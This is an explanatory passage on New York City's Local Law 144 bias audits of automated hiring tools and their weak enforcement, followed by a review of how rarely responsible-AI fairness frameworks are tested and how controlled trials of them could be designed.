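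The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces Local Law 144. Under the law, an employer may not use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote in the city unless the tool has had a bias audit and candidates have received notice, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The audit must date from the year before the tool's use, and the rules took effect on 5 July 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023). An independent auditor must carry out the audit, and the employer must publish the results.

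Suppose the invented CV tool shortlists 30% of the men who apply and 24% of the women. The auditor divides the lower rate by the higher one and reports an impact ratio of 0.80. The law sets no pass mark, and an employer with a low ratio may keep using the tool, although other laws still forbid discrimination. The audit covers only sex and race or ethnicity and doesn't account for qualifications, so it would miss the CV tool's failure to find qualified women over 50.

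Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates at first. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

The other employers may still have been following the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs didn't count. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the city takes this to mean the tool's output is the only factor in a decision, the most important one, or a reason to overrule the others. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test. If a company tells its recruiters to give a CV score no more weight than an interview, it can conclude that it needs no audit, even if recruiters rarely interview anyone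 with a low score. An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website therefore can't tell whether the employer is exempt, mistaken or ignoring the law.

New York City did little to check whether employers complied with its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made about hiring tools didn't reach the right department. An IT supplier's summary, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the city received only two complaints in two years. The number of complaints is a poor measure of how many employers complied, because rejected applicants may not know that software scored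 them.

The city had also checked 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, and the city agreed to adopt most of its recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

Employers now have more reason to expect an inspection. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert from the law firm WilmerHale dated 17 November, reports that DCWP has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Sam Levine, its commissioner for the past ten months, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has a reputation for aggressive enforcement. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. But Levine's early priorities also include pricing and subscriptions,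 so the department has to divide its attention between those and hiring tools.

Employers had published at least 116 audits under the law by early November 2024, while Singapore's voluntary method appears to have produced no comparable record of real systems. But the compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many employers should have published an audit. Employers with bad results may also be the least likely to publish. If the same employers published every year, researchers could follow their impact ratios over time. A rising ratio would not necessarily mean the tool had changed, since a company can also raise it by advertising to different applicants.

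### How developers test their frameworks

Berman and colleagues found 243 tools for responsible AI, excluded those that didn't fit their definition, and chose 27 for close study. They chose the 27 for variety, so their counts don't represent the whole field. Fifteen of the tools came from industry, and ten were software toolkits. They found no evidence that anyone used seven of the tools.

The 37 publications on these tools were mostly about whether people could use them. Developers ran workshops, watched people think aloud or worked through an example themselves. Only four publications directly discussed whether a tool was effective.

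Many papers described their tests as "realistic" or "real world". In one test, data scientists worked alone in a programming notebook with American census data from 1994. Others used the COMPAS or German credit datasets, which also dominate research on bias-reduction techniques. Such tests can reveal confusing instructions, but not what happens when someone finds a gap between groups and has to persuade a manager to delay a launch.

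Usability can conflict with a framework's purpose. Developers often wanted a tool that fit their existing work with as little effort as possible, but fairness frameworks are needed because existing ways of working don't reliably produce fair systems. Berman and colleagues cite a study comparing an automated tool with an interactive one, in which the researchers warned that automation could save time but reduce understanding. A team that chose the tool with better usability ratings might therefore learn less about its own model.

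A larger review reached a similar conclusion with a looser test. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, collected 226 tools and looked for any sign that the creators had checked whether their tools were usable or effective. They found such evidence for 82 tools (36.3%). They report that 151 tools had no validation, but the total implies 144.

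Even 36.3% is generous, because a hypothetical case study or a test of the software's code was enough to count as validation. Microsoft's checklist and an accountability framework from the US Government Accountability Office are the only two validated tools that cover every stage from the first idea to monitoring. Neither study of the checklist measured whether it makes systems fairer, so its validation doesn't show that it does.

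The validated tools are also mostly for developers. About 78% address developers, 18% an organisation's leaders and 10% the communities that a system affects. Only 17% cover deciding whether an AI system is worth having, and 23% cover deploying one. Leaders usually have the power to stop a project, but they are unlikely to use that power because of a framework they never read.

Controlled experiments are rarer still, and Deng and colleagues found only two among their 161 studies. One is presumably Boyd's datasheet experiment, which they cite and which measured whether engineers noticed ethical issues.

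### The case against trials, and designs that would answer it

Framework developers have reasonable explanations for the lack of trials. People disagree about what fairness is, so choosing one metric as a trial's outcome means taking a side. Companies seldom let researchers watch their teams. The tools and the work also change constantly, whereas experimenters usually assume that the treatment stays the same. Many developers barely have enough money to build a framework, let alone run a trial.

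Schools present some of the same difficulties. Pupils change classes, governments change the curriculum, and critics complain that tests measure test-taking skill. Researchers still run trials of teaching methods, and the US Department of Education's What Works Clearinghouse reviews the quality of those trials so that schools can see which results to trust. Berman and colleagues think AI researchers could learn from this, though they call education and medicine imperfect models.

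People disagree about what counts as fair, but a trial can allow for this by measuring several outcomes. It could fix a handful of metrics before it starts, let people affected by the systems choose the most important one, and publish the results for all of them. If a framework narrowed the gap in false positive rates but widened the gap in selection rates, readers could judge that result by their own values. Some outcomes are also much less controversial, such as a hospital unknowingly selecting the most expensive patients when it meant to select the sickest.

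Berman and colleagues recommend starting with a theory of change, a chain of steps that should lead from using the tool to its intended result. For a datasheet to work, the dataset's creators must record its limits, and other engineers must then read the datasheet before choosing the data and reject data that don't suit their purpose. Researchers can measure each step separately.

An invented trial of Chicago Booth's playbook shows why this is useful. Suppose 80 hospitals take part, and the researchers randomly choose 40 to receive the playbook:

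| Step | With the playbook | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Listed their algorithms | 34 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Compared patients' scores with their illnesses | 18 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Found a biased label | 12 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Corrected or withdrew the algorithm | 5 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

A study that stopped at the third step would report that the playbook helped four times as many hospitals find a problem. By the fourth step, the difference is only three hospitals, which could easily be due to chance. Seven hospitals found a biased label but did nothing about it, so a supplier's promise to correct such labels would be more useful than clearer instructions for finding them.

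The trial has to compare hospitals or teams, not individuals, because colleagues share what they learn. That makes it expensive. A standard formula gives a rough idea of the size for a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect:

teams needed in each group = 15.7 × (spread between teams / effect)²

Suppose the change in the gap between demographic groups varies across teams with a standard deviation of five percentage points. To detect that the framework narrows the gap by three points more than ordinary practice does, the trial would need 44 teams using the framework and 44 not using it. For a difference of five points, it would need 16 of each. A start-up could not supply that many teams. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products or features in a year, so the largest companies probably could, provided that enough of their teams measured a comparable gap.

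Where random assignment is impossible, Berman and colleagues suggest approximating it, for example by comparing changes over time in teams that do and don't adopt a framework. Results from one enthusiastic company may not hold elsewhere, so they also want studies at several sites that record how much pressure and support managers gave. Such studies make it harder to tell what caused a change, so short experiments would still help show which steps can work.

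Deng and colleagues add that researchers should study how measures work together. A checklist may achieve little without training for the people who fill it in and a manager who can stop a launch. If a company introduces all three at once and its systems become fairer, it will know that the package worked but not which parts to keep. It could find out by giving some teams the checklist alone and others the whole package.
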